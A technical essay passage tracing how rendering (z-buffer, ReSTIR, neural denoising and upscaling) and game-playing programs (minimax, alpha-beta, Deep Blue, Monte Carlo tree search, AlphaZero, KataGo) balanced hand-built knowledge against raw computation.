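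## Why video games kept rasterisation, and how path tracing reached them

Path tracing suited film because a studio can spend hours on one frame. A game that shows 60 frames a second has 16.7 milliseconds for each, and it can't render them in advance because the player decides where to look. Games therefore kept rasterisation, which projects surfaces onto pixels, long after the major film studios had switched to path tracing. When path tracing reached games, it used very few rays per pixel and relied heavily on reused samples and neural networks.

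Rasterisation was only partly the cleverer method, though, because games use a brute-force procedure called the z-buffer to decide which surface is visible at each pixel. The z-buffer had itself replaced a generation of more elaborate algorithms.

### The hidden-surface problem in 1974

When a renderer projects a scene onto the screen, several surfaces often land on the same pixel, and only the nearest should show. In *A Characterization of Ten Hidden-Surface Algorithms*, Sutherland, Sproull and Schumacker (1974) compared the main published ways of finding that surface. They found that all ten algorithms sorted surfaces, by depth or by position on the screen, and saved work by exploiting what they called coherence, the tendency of one part of a picture to resemble the next. For example, one line of an image is usually almost the same as the line above it, so a program can update its list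 of surfaces instead of building a new one.

The survey estimated how much work each algorithm would need to draw three imaginary scenes at 500 × 500 pixels. The scenes were a house with 100 faces turned towards the viewer, a harbour with 2,500 and a detailed harbour with 60,000. A simple comparison counted as one unit of work and the hardest geometric tests as about 100. The survey also included two brute-force methods for reference. One checks every face at every pixel. The other, now known as the z-buffer, needs enough memory to store a depth for every pixel.

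| Method | House | Harbour | Detailed harbour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roberts (1963) | 2.4 million | 510 million | 31 billion |
| Newell and colleagues (1972) | 0.14 million | 1.4 million | 71 million |
| Watkins (1970) | 0.47 million | 3 million | 64 million |
| Romney and colleagues (1967) | 0.77 million | 2.9 million | 14 million |
| Brute force without depth memory | 2.5 billion | 62 billion | 1,500 billion |
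| Brute force with depth memory | 7.5 million | 7.5 million | 7.5 million |

The last row stays constant because the work depends on the area to be drawn, and a more detailed scene has more faces but smaller ones. The picture has 250,000 pixels, an average of three surfaces overlap at each, and each depth check takes 10 units of work, for a total of 7.5 million units. Roberts's method tests edges against objects, so its work grows roughly with the square of the scene's complexity. Between the house and the detailed harbour, the number of faces rises 600-fold and the work his method requires rises about 13,000-fold.

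The z-buffer therefore needed more computation than all ten algorithms on the house and less than all ten on the detailed harbour. This is a crossover too, but it comes from larger scenes rather than faster machines. Sutherland and colleagues warned that their figures were crude and that only differences of about a hundredfold or more were reliable. By that standard, Romney's method, which worked only for triangles that did not intersect, roughly tied with the z-buffer on the detailed harbour.

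The survey gave the z-buffer one paragraph, which noted a "hazard with edge effects". It called brute force "ridiculously expensive" even for the house, which is true only of the version without depth memory. For future progress, it recommended new combinations of sorting methods. It also described reusing work from one frame to the next as very promising but very hard, because a program would have to compute and store a lot of extra information.

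### Why the z-buffer became the standard

A renderer with a z-buffer stores a depth for every pixel and sets it to the largest possible value before each frame. It then draws the triangles one at a time. At each pixel that a triangle covers, it compares the triangle's depth with the stored one. If the new triangle is nearer, its colour and depth replace the old ones, and otherwise nothing changes. Suppose a wall 8 metres away covers a pixel first, then a chair at 3 metres, then a table at 5 metres. The chair replaces the wall, but the table is farther away than the chair, so the pixel still shows the chair.

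The program can draw the triangles in any order, even if they cut through each other, so it needs no sorting or special cases. Each pixel needs only a comparison and an overwrite, and pixels don't affect one another, so many can be processed in parallel.

The obstacle was memory, which the 1974 cost estimates deliberately left out. Programs of the time typically stored depth with 18 or 20 bits, so storing the depths of 250,000 pixels would have taken about 5 million bits. According to Ohio State's *Graphics Hardware Advancements*, a memory chip available in 1970 held 1,024 bits. The depths alone would have filled about 4,900 such chips, compared with about 240 for a black-and-white image at one bit per pixel.

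Edwin Catmull, later a co-founder of Pixar, described the z-buffer in his 1974 doctoral thesis, a few months after Wolfgang Straßer had described the same idea in Berlin. As memory became cheaper, engineers began building the method into hardware. Turner Whitted's enhanced frame buffer of 1981 added circuits that compared depths without using the main processor. A US patent, *High speed Z-buffer with dynamic random access memory* (1987), described a version made from standard memory chips, with 16 bits of depth per pixel.

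Speed of access then mattered as much as capacity, because each depth test has to read a value, compare it and perhaps write a new one. In 1994, *FBRAM*, by Deering, Schlapp and Lavelle, presented a memory chip that did the comparison internally, so the graphics processor only had to send it the new pixel. One chip held 10 million bits, twice what was needed to store the depths of a 1974 picture. It did these operations ten times faster than ordinary video memory, and a set of chips could test up to 400 million pixels a second. Memory bandwidth was still limited on cheaper machines, and some Nintendo 64 games avoided the z-buffer for part or all of the picture to save it.

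Sorting became an optional way to save time. If a game draws nearby objects first, the depth test rejects many hidden pixels before the program computes their colours. A poor order slows the program but does not make the picture wrong, whereas in the older algorithms a sorting mistake could put the wrong surface in front.

### The approximations games rely on

Rasterisation with a z-buffer finds which surfaces are visible from the camera. Shadows, reflections and indirect light depend on what is visible from other points in the scene, and games have used a separate approximation for each. For shadows, they use the shadow maps that film studios once relied on.

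Many games use baked lighting for indirect light. The developers compute the light before release, often by path tracing on the studio's own computers, and store it in textures, so the player's machine only has to look it up. This can look excellent, but if a player knocks down a wall or the sun sets, the floor keeps its stored light, which is now wrong. Developers also have to wait for the light to be recomputed whenever they alter a level.

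Games can't use fixed lighting for moving objects, so they place light probes around the level. Each probe stores the light that arrives at one point from all directions, and the game lights a character with a blend of the nearest probes. The blend can include probes from both sides of a thin wall, which makes a dark room glow with daylight from outside. Small objects between probes also get lighting that is too smooth, because no probe records the shadow in the corner where they stand.

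Screen-space reflections use the finished picture in place of the scene. The program follows a reflected ray across the depths stored for each pixel until the ray passes behind a surface, then copies the colour there. The picture contains only what the camera can see, so a puddle can't reflect the underside of a bridge, and a tower's reflection disappears when the player looks down and the tower leaves the screen.

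Games with many lamps often divide the screen into tiles and list the lamps that matter in each. This typically requires cutting off each lamp's light beyond a limited area, which introduces bias (Bitterli, Wyman and colleagues, 2020, *Spatiotemporal reservoir resampling for real-time ray tracing with dynamic direct lighting*).

Path tracing would replace all of these with one procedure, as it did in film. The difficulty is the number of rays.

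### The ray budget of a game frame

A 4K display has 3840 × 2160 pixels, or about 8.3 million. At 60 frames a second, the game must produce 498 million pixels a second. A short path might visit three surfaces, using one ray to find each surface and one shadow ray from each surface to a lamp. At six rays per pixel, the game needs about 3 billion rays a second.

That is enough for one sample per pixel. Disney's researchers traced 512 per pixel for the film scenes described in the previous section. At that sample count, a 4K game would need about 1.5 trillion rays a second. Getting from one sample to 512 through faster hardware alone would take nine doublings in speed, or about 18 years at two years each. By the square-root rule, a picture made with one sample per pixel has about 23 times as much noise as one made with 512.

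Bitterli and colleagues found that a GeForce RTX 2080 Ti, a consumer graphics card from 2018, took 6 milliseconds to trace eight shadow rays per pixel in a subway scene. At 1920 × 1080 pixels, the resolution of their main examples, that is about 2.8 billion rays a second. At this speed, six rays per pixel at 4K would take 18 milliseconds, slightly longer than the time available for the whole frame, and the card would still have to compute the colours. Rays that bounce in random directions usually take longer than shadow rays, because neighbouring rays need different parts of the scene's data.

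In the same tests, rasterising the visible surfaces took only 1 to 2 milliseconds, so the researchers used rasterisation to find the first surface at each pixel and started tracing rays from there. Many programs that trace light paths in real time still use the z-buffer this way, since it gives the same first surface as a camera ray for much less work.

### Ray-tracing hardware

Testing every ray against every triangle would take too long, so a ray tracer groups nearby triangles into boxes, puts those boxes into larger boxes, and continues until one box holds the whole scene. If a ray misses a box, the program skips everything inside it. If each level splits the triangles in half, a million triangles need only about 20 levels.

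From 2018, Nvidia sold consumer graphics cards with dedicated circuits for testing rays against boxes and triangles. *Physically Based Rendering* says this hardware lets more developers consider path tracing, and expects their ideas to advance the technique. The use of boxes is an algorithmic insight that the chip designers built into the hardware.

Dedicated circuits trace each ray faster, but a game can still trace only a few per pixel. Choosing those rays well is very important in a scene with thousands of lamps, because a shadow ray to a randomly chosen lamp usually contributes almost nothing.

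### ReSTIR: reusing samples between pixels and frames

Bitterli and colleagues introduced a method called ReSTIR for this problem. A program can estimate how much light a lamp would contribute without tracing a ray, by multiplying the lamp's brightness by the surface's reflectance and by a factor for distance and angle. It needs a shadow ray only to check whether something blocks the light. ReSTIR can therefore consider many lamps quickly and trace rays to very few.

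1. **Draw candidates.** For each pixel, the program picks points on lamps at random, by some easy rule. In one demonstration it picked 32. It gives each candidate a weight w = p̂/p, where p̂ is the estimated contribution and p is the probability density with which the easy rule picks that point.
2. **Keep one.** The program goes through the candidates in turn and stores only the current choice, the number seen so far and the sum of their weights. This small record is the reservoir. Each new candidate replaces the stored one with probability equal to its weight divided by the sum so far. With weights of 1, 3 and 4, the second candidate replaces the first with probability 3/4, and the third replaces the survivor with probability 4/8. Their final chances are 1/8, 3/8 and 4/8, in proportion to their weights.
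3. **Reuse the previous frame.** The program works out where the surface was one frame earlier and merges that pixel's reservoir into the current one. The stored lamp enters as a single candidate carrying the combined weight of all those it had competed with, corrected for the new position. The old reservoir can count for at most 20 times as many candidates as the new one, so that outdated choices don't dominate.
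4. **Reuse neighbouring pixels.** The program does the same with a few pixels chosen at random within a radius of 30 pixels.
5. **Trace and shade.** The program traces a shadow ray to the lamp that remains. In the simplest version, with one pixel and light of one colour, the estimate is the average weight of all the candidates if the lamp is visible, and zero if something blocks it.

Merging reservoirs takes the same time however many candidates each one represents. A pixel that starts with 32 candidates can inherit 640 more from earlier frames, for a total of 672. After merging with five neighbours that have done the same, its reservoir can represent about 4,000, although many will be duplicates.

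For equal error, an unbiased version of ReSTIR was 6 to 60 times as fast as the best earlier methods, and a biased version was 35 to 65 times as fast. If hardware speed doubles every two years, the unbiased version's gain equals about 5 to 12 years of hardware progress, and the biased version's equals about 10 to 12. On a Titan RTX card, an amusement park scene with 3.4 million light-emitting triangles took just under 50 milliseconds a frame, or about 20 frames a second, at 1920 × 1080 pixels with at most eight rays per pixel. A scene with 11,000 such triangles took 15 milliseconds, or about 67 frames a second. The gain is probably smaller in a scene lit only by the sun, where choosing which light to sample is easy.

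These results cover only direct light at the first visible surface. In 2021, Ouyang and colleagues extended the approach to indirect light with ReSTIR GI.

The main alternative to ReSTIR was to organise the lights in a tree, which lets a program find the important ones quickly but needs updating whenever they move. In the subway scene, the tree took 48 milliseconds. Choosing from 256 random candidates per pixel, without reusing any samples, gave similar quality in about 16 milliseconds. A simple procedure that suits graphics chips beat a more sophisticated data structure, and reusing samples then multiplied its advantage.

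Sample reuse also exploits frame-to-frame coherence, which the 1974 survey described as promising but hard to use. This requires storing extra information, in this case the reservoirs, and modern graphics cards have plenty of memory for them.

### Why games accept bias

The two versions of ReSTIR show the crossover described at the start of the report. A lamp that lights a neighbouring pixel well may be hidden from the current pixel, so reusing it without accounting for this makes the picture too dark near edges and shadows. The biased version reduces the problem by ignoring neighbours whose depth differs by more than 10% or whose surface faces a direction more than 25 degrees away. The unbiased version removes the bias by correcting the weights, but produces more noise for the same rendering time.

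In the subway scene, choosing lamps without reuse left an average relative error of 116% after 20 milliseconds. With reuse, the error was 45% for the unbiased version and 25% for the biased version, both after about 17 milliseconds. The unbiased version usually becomes more accurate than the biased one at around one second per frame. A game running at 60 frames a second has far less time than that and a film studio has far more, so their different choices are consistent with the same mathematics.

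### Denoising, upscaling and generated frames

ReSTIR still leaves visible noise, and a real-time denoiser has to remove it within a few milliseconds. Like the film denoisers, it averages nearby pixels, but it also relies heavily on previous frames, so the image lags when the light changes suddenly, and a moving object can leave a faint trail. Developers used to write separate filters for shadows, reflections and indirect light. In 2023, Nvidia introduced Ray Reconstruction, a neural network that replaces several such filters.

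Good sampling still matters with better denoisers. Bitterli and colleagues ran the same denoiser on images of a carousel rendered with different sampling methods. The denoiser improved all of them, but it could not restore details that the samples had missed.

Upscaling lets a game render fewer pixels by drawing a smaller picture, which a program then enlarges to fit the screen. A neural network can do better than ordinary enlargement because it combines several frames. The game shifts the camera by a fraction of a pixel each time, so successive frames sample slightly different points, and the network learns from examples how to fit them together. Nvidia's system is called Deep Learning Super Sampling, or DLSS. Jon Peddie, an industry analyst, notes in SIGGRAPH's *Do We Have Enough Shaders?* (2024) that AMD and Intel have developed similar technologies.

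Frame generation inserts whole frames between the rendered ones. A program estimates how each part of the picture moves from one rendered frame to the next and draws the positions in between. Nvidia introduced this in 2022 with one generated frame per rendered frame, and raised the limit to three in 2025. The game looks smoother but responds slightly later to the player, because the next rendered frame has to be ready before the program can fill the gap. Frame generation therefore works poorly if the game renders too few frames.

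### How much of the picture comes from path tracing

Suppose a game renders at 1920 × 1080, upscales the picture to 3840 × 2160, and inserts three generated frames after each rendered one. It renders one pixel for every four in an upscaled frame, and one frame in every four, so it renders only 1 in 16 of the pixels the player sees.

Rendering 60 frames a second and displaying 240, with six rays per rendered pixel, takes about 750 million rays a second. Tracing every displayed pixel would take about 12 billion, or 16 times as many. That difference equals four doublings of hardware performance, or about eight years of progress.

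Path tracing supplies more than one sixteenth of the picture's information, because the network mostly rearranges and combines light that the game computed for earlier frames. But the rendered pixels are themselves imperfect, since each starts as a noisy estimate that a denoiser must clean up. In such a game, path tracing determines the overall lighting, although a network supplies most of the finished pixels.

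Darwesh Singh, who runs the chip company Bolt Graphics, objects to this trend. He told Peddie that networks give a lower-quality approximation of the real computation and need a lot of data and computing power to train. Singh wants faster hardware for the real computation, which his company develops. He has a point about quality, because a network can produce plausible but wrong detail. But without the network, a player using hardware at the same price would get a noisier picture or a lower frame rate.

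### Path tracing in released games

Early path-traced games had simple scenes. Nvidia's *Quake II RTX* (2019) applied the technique to a shooter from 1997, whose levels contain few triangles by modern standards. *Cyberpunk 2077*, set in a large, detailed city, gained a path-tracing mode in 2023, and *Alan Wake 2* launched with one later that year. Both games can run without it, so their developers also had to maintain the older lighting methods.

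Path tracing saves less labour in games than in film, where that saving helped persuade studios to switch. A film studio controls its own computers, so it can stop preparing shadow maps once it has switched, but a game developer has to support whatever machines players own. *Indiana Jones and the Great Circle* (2024) and *Doom: The Dark Ages* (2025) avoid some of this work by requiring ray-tracing hardware, though full path tracing remains an option for faster cards.

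Researchers have also begun to use neural networks in the light calculation itself. In 2021, Thomas Müller and colleagues described a small network that learns, while the program runs, how much light leaves each surface. The renderer can then stop tracing a path after a bounce or two and use the network's estimate for the remaining light. The network serves the same purpose as the irradiance caches that film studios once used, but it replaces their hand-written interpolation rules with learning. It reduces noise but reintroduces some bias.

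### Blinn's law

In the 1980s, the graphics researcher Jim Blinn observed that "as technology advances, rendering time remains constant." Peddie explains that animators use faster computers to make more complex scenes with more sophisticated methods, rather than to finish the same scenes sooner. Film rendering has roughly followed this pattern. In games, the display sets the rendering time, so developers can use faster hardware only for better pictures or more frames.

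Blinn's law helps explain why hand-built approximations last so long. A faster graphics card could run an older game with far more rays per pixel, but players expect larger worlds and higher resolution from the next game. Moving from 1920 × 1080 to 3840 × 2160 alone uses up a fourfold gain in speed without adding any samples per pixel.

Peddie asked Blinn whether the demand for computing had a limit, and Blinn replied, "Well, of course, but you and I won't find it." Tim Sweeney, the head of Epic Games, which makes the widely used Unreal Engine, said in the same SIGGRAPH article that games could easily use ten times the performance of current chips. He added that computer-made people would still look wrong even on an infinitely fast chip, because nobody had good enough algorithms for faces, body movement or conversation. McCarthy made a similar point when he replied to Moravec that speed can't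 make up for a missing method. Sweeney expected AI trained on large amounts of data about human behaviour to solve these problems, possibly by 2030, and guessed that it might need no more graphics performance than the chips of 2024 already had.

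## Expert knowledge and deep search in chess and Go

Chess and Go allow a clear comparison between knowledge and computation, because two programs can play each other to determine which is stronger. Early chess programmers tried to copy how experts choose moves, but they got better results once they let the computer examine every move. The strongest programs now also learn from data how to judge a position, so programmers no longer specify what makes a position good.

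### Searching a game tree

In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950), the mathematician Claude Shannon estimated that a complete analysis of chess would have to follow 10¹²⁰ lines of play. A computer checking one line per microsecond would need more than 10⁹⁰ years to choose its first move. Shannon proposed that a program look a few moves ahead and estimate how good each resulting position is with a formula called an evaluation function.

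His example gives each side 9 points for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn. It subtracts half a point for certain weak pawns and adds a tenth of a point for each legal move. The piece values were already standard in chess, and the other two numbers were his rough guesses. Most of the expert knowledge in later chess programs went into scoring positions this way.

To choose a move, the program assumes that each player will pick the best option available. In Shannon's illustration, White has three possible moves and Black has three replies to each. Black's best replies leave White with scores of +1, −7 and −6, so White chooses the first of the three moves. This procedure is called minimax because White maximises the score and Black minimises it.

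### Alpha-beta pruning

A program can reach the same decision with less work. Suppose it has examined all three replies to White's first move and found that the move is worth +1. It then turns to the second move, and the first reply it tries leads to −7. The other two replies no longer matter, because Black can limit White to −7 at best and White's first move is worth more. The program skips them, and it also skips the remaining two replies to the third move after the first one leads to −6. It therefore examines only five of the nine positions.

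The saving depends on the order in which the program tries the moves. If it starts with the −7 move and then tries the −6 move, it has to examine all nine positions. Programs therefore try the most promising moves first. *A Review of Game-Tree Pruning* (Marsland, 1986) describes some common rules, such as starting with captures, or with a move that refuted a different line.

A chess position has about 35 legal moves. If an alpha-beta search always tries the best move first, it has to examine 2W^(D/2) − 1 final positions to look D turns ahead, where W is the number of moves per position, D is even, and each player's turn counts separately.

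| Turns ahead | All lines | Fewest possible with alpha-beta |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,225 | 69 |
| 4 | 1.5 million | 2,449 |
| 6 | 1.8 billion | 85,749 |
| 8 | 2.3 trillion | 3 million |

When a program searches four turns ahead, ideal pruning cuts the work about 600-fold, equal to roughly 18 years of hardware progress at one doubling every two years. At eight turns, it cuts the work 750,000-fold, or 39 years. Real programs save less because they order moves imperfectly. Still, the deep searches that people call brute force were practical only because of pruning, an algorithmic idea that gives exactly the same answer as the full search.

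Looking one turn further ahead multiplies the work by 35 without pruning and by about 6 with ideal pruning, so even in the ideal case each extra turn takes about five years of hardware progress.

### Every move or only the plausible ones

Shannon distinguished two strategies for chess programs. A "type A" program examines every move to a fixed depth. Shannon did not know about alpha-beta pruning, and he calculated that looking three moves ahead for each side would mean examining about a billion positions, which would take more than 16 minutes per move at one microsecond per position. The program would also play badly, because it might stop searching halfway through an exchange of queens and score the position as a queen ahead.

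A "type B" program follows captures and checks until the position is quiet, and examines only moves that look worthwhile. Shannon preferred this approach, partly because of experiments in which the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot asked chess masters to think aloud. One master considered 16 variations and 44 positions before choosing his move. Shannon thought that a computer should calculate more than a person does, but that even a little selection would save a great deal of work. He also warned against discarding moves that only look bad, such as sacrifices.

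Most programmers chose type B until the 1970s, according to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Claude Shannon*. This approach was difficult because a plausible-move selector has to be almost perfect. If it keeps the best move 95% of the time, it has only a 13% chance of never dropping the best move in a 40-move game (0.95⁴⁰). At 99%, it drops the best move at least once in about a third of games. The selector also filters moves deeper in the search, where it can overlook the opponent's best reply.

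David Slate and Larry Atkin, at Northwestern University, wrote the leading program of the decade, named Chess. Up to version 3.6 it was a type B program, and it won the first three North American computer championships. Chessprogramming wiki's *Chess (Program)* quotes their explanation of why they gave up that approach in 1973. They had developed "profound dissatisfactions" with their plausible-move generator, and their colleague Peter Frey's suggestion led them to search all moves instead, "ostensibly a more primitive algorithm". Their code had also become so tangled that they had trouble even finding the evaluation function.

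Version 4.0 won its first tournament within months of the rewrite, with little testing. It lost to a program called Chaos at the 1974 world championship, but later versions kept winning, and the program won eight of the first ten North American titles. The change to full-width search doesn't explain all of this success, because Slate and Atkin also reorganised the program and later ran it on faster computers. Part of the benefit was that the simpler design saved the programmers work by making the program easier to maintain and improve.

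The 1980 world computer championship gave a more direct comparison. Chaos, one of the last selective programs, tied for first place with Belle, which used purpose-built chess circuits to search more positions. Belle won the play-off convincingly. In *Computer Chess and Search*, Marsland (1991) called this perhaps the best evidence yet that deeper search more than makes up for missing knowledge. He also reports that Cray Blitz's developers gave up selective search once they had a faster computer, because the time it saved was often not worth the risk.

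Later programs returned to selective search in a safer form. Modern programs often search unpromising moves less deeply, then search them fully if the shallow result looks good. In null-move pruning, the program tests what happens if the opponent gets a free turn, and stops examining that line if its own position is still excellent. Both techniques use a small search to determine what to skip, whereas older selective programs relied on hand-written rules about what good moves look like.

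### How far "brute force" describes Deep Blue

At a conference panel in 1984, experts disagreed about when a computer would be the undisputed master of chess. Marsland records that one said in five years and two said around the end of the century. Marsland's own answer was "never, or not until the limits on human skill are known". In May 1997, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, 3½–2½, after losing to him 4–2 the year before.

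*Deep Blue* (2002), by Murray Campbell, Joseph Hoane and Feng-hsiung Hsu, describes the machine as 30 linked computers with 16 chess chips each, or 480 chips in all. Each chip generated moves, searched the last few turns of a line and evaluated positions in hardware. In *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips* (1999), Hsu puts the speed of one chip at 2 to 2.5 million positions a second, which would give about a billion for the whole machine. During the match, the machine averaged 126 million positions a second in its longer searches.

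Deep Blue got its speed from many chips running in parallel, but much of the shortfall arose because an alpha-beta search is hard to divide among them. The program can skip a branch only after it has the result of an earlier one, so chips working at the same time either wait or do work that turns out to be unnecessary.

In about three minutes, Deep Blue could search all lines to an average depth of about 12 turns, but it followed some forcing lines to more than 20. One rule, called a singular extension, made the program search further when one reply was much better than all the others, because a mistake about that reply would change the result of the whole line.

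The evaluation function recognised about 8,000 features, including details of pawn structure and king safety. The designers listed "Chip speed is secondary" among their principles in slides for the chip conference Hot Chips. They wanted the chip to include every evaluation term from chess books, along with new terms for the known weaknesses of computers. The team also had a library of opening moves and help from grandmasters, and Hsu reports that they adjusted the evaluation between games of the match.

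"Brute force" therefore describes Deep Blue's search fairly well but its evaluation poorly. In a talk after the match, the chip's designer said that a single chip, slowed five- to tenfold, had beaten commercial programs 10–0, and he credited the work on typical computer weaknesses. Ten games are a small test, and he was judging his own design, but the result suggests that raw speed was not the machine's only advantage. Few chess programs had ever contained more hand-written chess knowledge than Deep Blue, so Sutton's account of it as a victory for massive search over methods based on human understanding is accurate only as a comparison with its rivals.

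### Why the same approach failed in Go

Two Go players take turns placing stones on a board of 19 by 19 lines, trying to surround territory. A typical position has about 250 legal moves. At Deep Blue's match speed, a program could examine about 23 billion positions in three minutes. With ideal pruning, that would be enough to search 12 turns ahead in chess but only 8 in Go.

A search of eight turns could still be useful if the program could judge the final positions. Counting pieces gives a rough idea of who is ahead in chess, but no simple count works in Go. A group of stones may look strong but be doomed, and its fate can depend on a stone on the far side of the board that becomes important 50 moves later. Programmers wrote elaborate rules for recognising safe groups and territory, but these worked poorly. In 1998, Martin Müller, a strong amateur, gave the leading program Many Faces of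 Go a 29-stone head start and still won.

John McCarthy drew a similar distinction in a passage quoted in the Chessprogramming wiki's *Alpha Beta*. He wrote that chess programs rely on the game's limited branching, and that the ideas that work for chess are inadequate for Go.

### Monte Carlo tree search

Programmers got around the evaluation problem by having the computer finish the game. From a given position, the program plays random moves for both sides until the end, when territory is easy to count, and records who won. Bernd Brügmann tried this in 1993. One such game, called a playout, provides almost no information, but the average of many gives an estimate of the winning rate. The typical error shrinks with the square root of the number of playouts. For an even position, it is about 5 percentage points after 100 playouts and about half a point after 10,000.

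More playouts don't remove the bias, however. Random opponents miss obvious replies, so a move that sets a crude trap can have a high winning rate and be a blunder against a competent player. In 2006, Rémi Coulom combined playouts with a growing search tree in his program Crazy Stone, which won that year's Computer Olympiad on the small 9 × 9 board. The method, Monte Carlo tree search, repeats four steps:

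1. **Selection.** The program starts from the current position and follows the tree, choosing a move at each position by a formula.
2. **Expansion.** When it reaches a position outside the tree, it adds that position.
3. **Playout.** It finishes the game with random or nearly random moves.
4. **Update.** It records the result at every position along the path.

Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári supplied the best-known selection formula, called UCT, in the same year. The program chooses the move with the highest value of

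w/n + c √(ln N / n)

- n is the number of times the program has tried this move, and w is the number of wins that followed.
- N is the number of times it has visited the position.
- c is a constant that sets how much it explores.

The first term favours moves that have done well, and the second favours moves it has seldom tried. Suppose c = 1 and the program has visited a position 100 times:

| Move | Tries | Wins | Winning rate | Exploration term | Total |
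|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 36 | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.88 |
| B | 30 | 15 | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.89 |
| C | 10 | 3 | 0.30 | 0.68 | 0.98 |

The program tries C next, although C has the worst record, because ten tries are weak evidence. If C again wins only three of ten games, its total falls to about 0.79 and the program moves on to B. Over time, the program spends most of its effort on the best moves.

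The program uses the same formula to choose the opponent's moves in the tree, but from the opponent's side. Once it has tried the reply that refutes a crude trap, it chooses that reply more and more often, and the trap's winning rate falls. More computation therefore reduces the bias as well as the noise, and Kocsis and Szepesvári proved that the method settles on the best move given enough time. The method is selective, as Shannon wanted, but it never permanently rules out a move.

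Within two years, the program MoGo, running on about 800 processor cores, beat a professional on the full board with a head start of nine stones. In 2013, Crazy Stone beat another professional with a head start of four. The best programs still used human knowledge, because their playouts followed hand-written or learned patterns.

### From AlphaGo to AlphaZero

AlphaGo, from the London company DeepMind, added neural networks to this search. David Silver, Aja Huang and colleagues described it in 2016 in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*. A policy network estimated which moves were promising, and a value network estimated who would win. The policy network first learned to predict moves from about 30 million positions in games between strong human players, then improved by playing against versions of itself. The value network learned from self-play games.

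The selection formula changed to make use of the policy network. In simplified form, the program chose the move with the highest value of

Q + c · P · √N / (1 + n)

Q is the move's average result so far, and P is the probability that the policy network assigns to it. If P is 0.4 for one untried move and 0.01 for another, the exploration term is 40 times as large for the first. The policy network does the job of Shannon's plausible-move selector, but it learned from data which moves to favor, and a low P only delays the search of a move.

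AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015, and in March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, 4–1. "Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search" (2016) reports that AlphaGo evaluated thousands of times fewer positions against Fan Hui than Deep Blue had against Kasparov. AlphaGo didn't necessarily use less computation, because its large neural networks needed far more arithmetic per position than Deep Blue's chess chips.

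DeepMind then removed most of the remaining human knowledge:

| Program | Human games | Built-in game knowledge besides the rules | Random playouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo (2016) | Yes | Features such as captures in progress | Yes |
| AlphaGo Zero (2017) | No | Symmetry of the Go board | No |
| AlphaZero (2017) | No | Very little | No |

AlphaGo Zero started with random play and learned from its own searches. After each search, it trained its policy network to predict which moves the search had visited most, and its value network to predict who would win the game. The improved networks made the next search stronger, which gave better training data. After three days and 4.9 million games, it won 100–0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol.

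Better methods explain much of that result. During play, AlphaGo Zero used four of Google's specialised AI chips (TPUs), while its defeated predecessor had used 48. DeepMind also tested design changes separately. Switching to a newer type of network with shortcut connections between layers and combining the policy and value networks into one each added about 600 Elo points. On the Elo scale, a lead of 200 points means an expected score of about 76%.

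Search stayed essential even with a very good network. After 40 days of training, AlphaGo Zero had a rating of 5,185 with search. Its network alone, choosing moves without looking ahead, was rated only 3,055, slightly below the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Fan Hui.

AlphaZero used one method for Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess). In chess it trained for nine hours and then played 1,000 games against Stockfish, the leading conventional program, winning 155 and losing 6. It examined about 60,000 positions a second, compared with about 60 million for Stockfish. Critics objected that the two machines were hard to compare because AlphaZero ran on TPUs, which Stockfish could not use.

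The training took a great deal of computing power. DeepMind used 5,000 TPUs to generate the games, each with a peak speed of about 92 trillion simple operations a second. The fastest supercomputer of 1997 performed about one trillion operations a second, so at those speeds it would have needed more than 400 years to do the nine hours of training. The comparison is rough because the machines' speeds are for different kinds of arithmetic, but it supports Nielsen's guess that a self-taught program could not have competed with Deep Blue in 1997.

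### KataGo and the cost of leaving knowledge out

A program that learns everything from its own games may need far more of them than one that gets some help. David Wu measured this with his Go program KataGo in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019). KataGo learned by self-play like AlphaZero, but within 19 days on fewer than 30 graphics chips it became stronger than ELF OpenGo, Facebook's copy of AlphaZero's approach. ELF OpenGo had trained for two weeks on about 2,000 such chips. Wu estimates that KataGo needed 50 times less computation, equivalent to about 11 years of hardware progress.

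Many of the improvements would work in other games. For example, KataGo played most of its training moves after a short search and used a long search for the rest. Short searches produced more finished games, which helped the network learn who tends to win, while long searches gave it better examples of which moves to prefer.

Other improvements relied on knowledge of Go. KataGo learned to predict who would own each point of the board at the end, as well as who would win, so a finished game gives it 361 more results to learn from, while AlphaZero gets only the winner. Wu also gave the network some facts as inputs, such as which stones the opponent could capture with a well-known sequence of moves called a ladder.

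He removed the main techniques one at a time to see how much longer training would take. It would have taken about 1.65 times as long without the ownership and score predictions, and about 1.55 times as long without the Go-specific inputs. Multiplied together, the savings from all the techniques tested come to a factor of about 9, and those from the two that depended on Go come to about 2.6. This knowledge of Go saved computing without limiting how strong KataGo could become, much as a better sampler saves computing in rendering without limiting the quality of the image.

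Self-play also leaves gaps in what a program learns. In 2022, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent to exploit KataGo, and it won more than 97% of its games even when KataGo searched deeply enough to be far stronger than any human. The opponent led KataGo to form an unusual ring of stones, then surrounded and captured the ring, which KataGo had misjudged as safe. Amateurs learned to use the same strategy without a computer's help. In the millions of games KataGo had played, the pattern had not come up often enough for it to learn from.

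### Trading training against search

A program can use computation before the game, by training longer, or during it, by searching more. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Andy Jones, 2021) measured how well one substitutes for the other. Jones trained many AlphaZero-style programs of different sizes to play Hex on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9. In Hex, each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board.

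For every tenfold increase in training, a program could do about 15 times less searching and play equally well. If one program needs to examine 1,500 positions per move, another with ten times the training needs about 100. This trade-off ends once the program examines only one position per move. Training is done once but search is repeated at every move, so long training is worthwhile for a program that will play many games.

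Jones also found that a program with twice its opponent's compute won about two games in three, over the range where neither played perfectly. Perfect play required about seven times as much compute with each step up in board width. These relations were regular enough for him to predict results on larger boards from those on smaller ones. However, Hex on a 9 × 9 board is much simpler than Go. Jones also held the basic algorithm constant, so his results cover the gains from adding compute to one method but not the gains from inventing a better one.

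### Modern chess programs on old hardware

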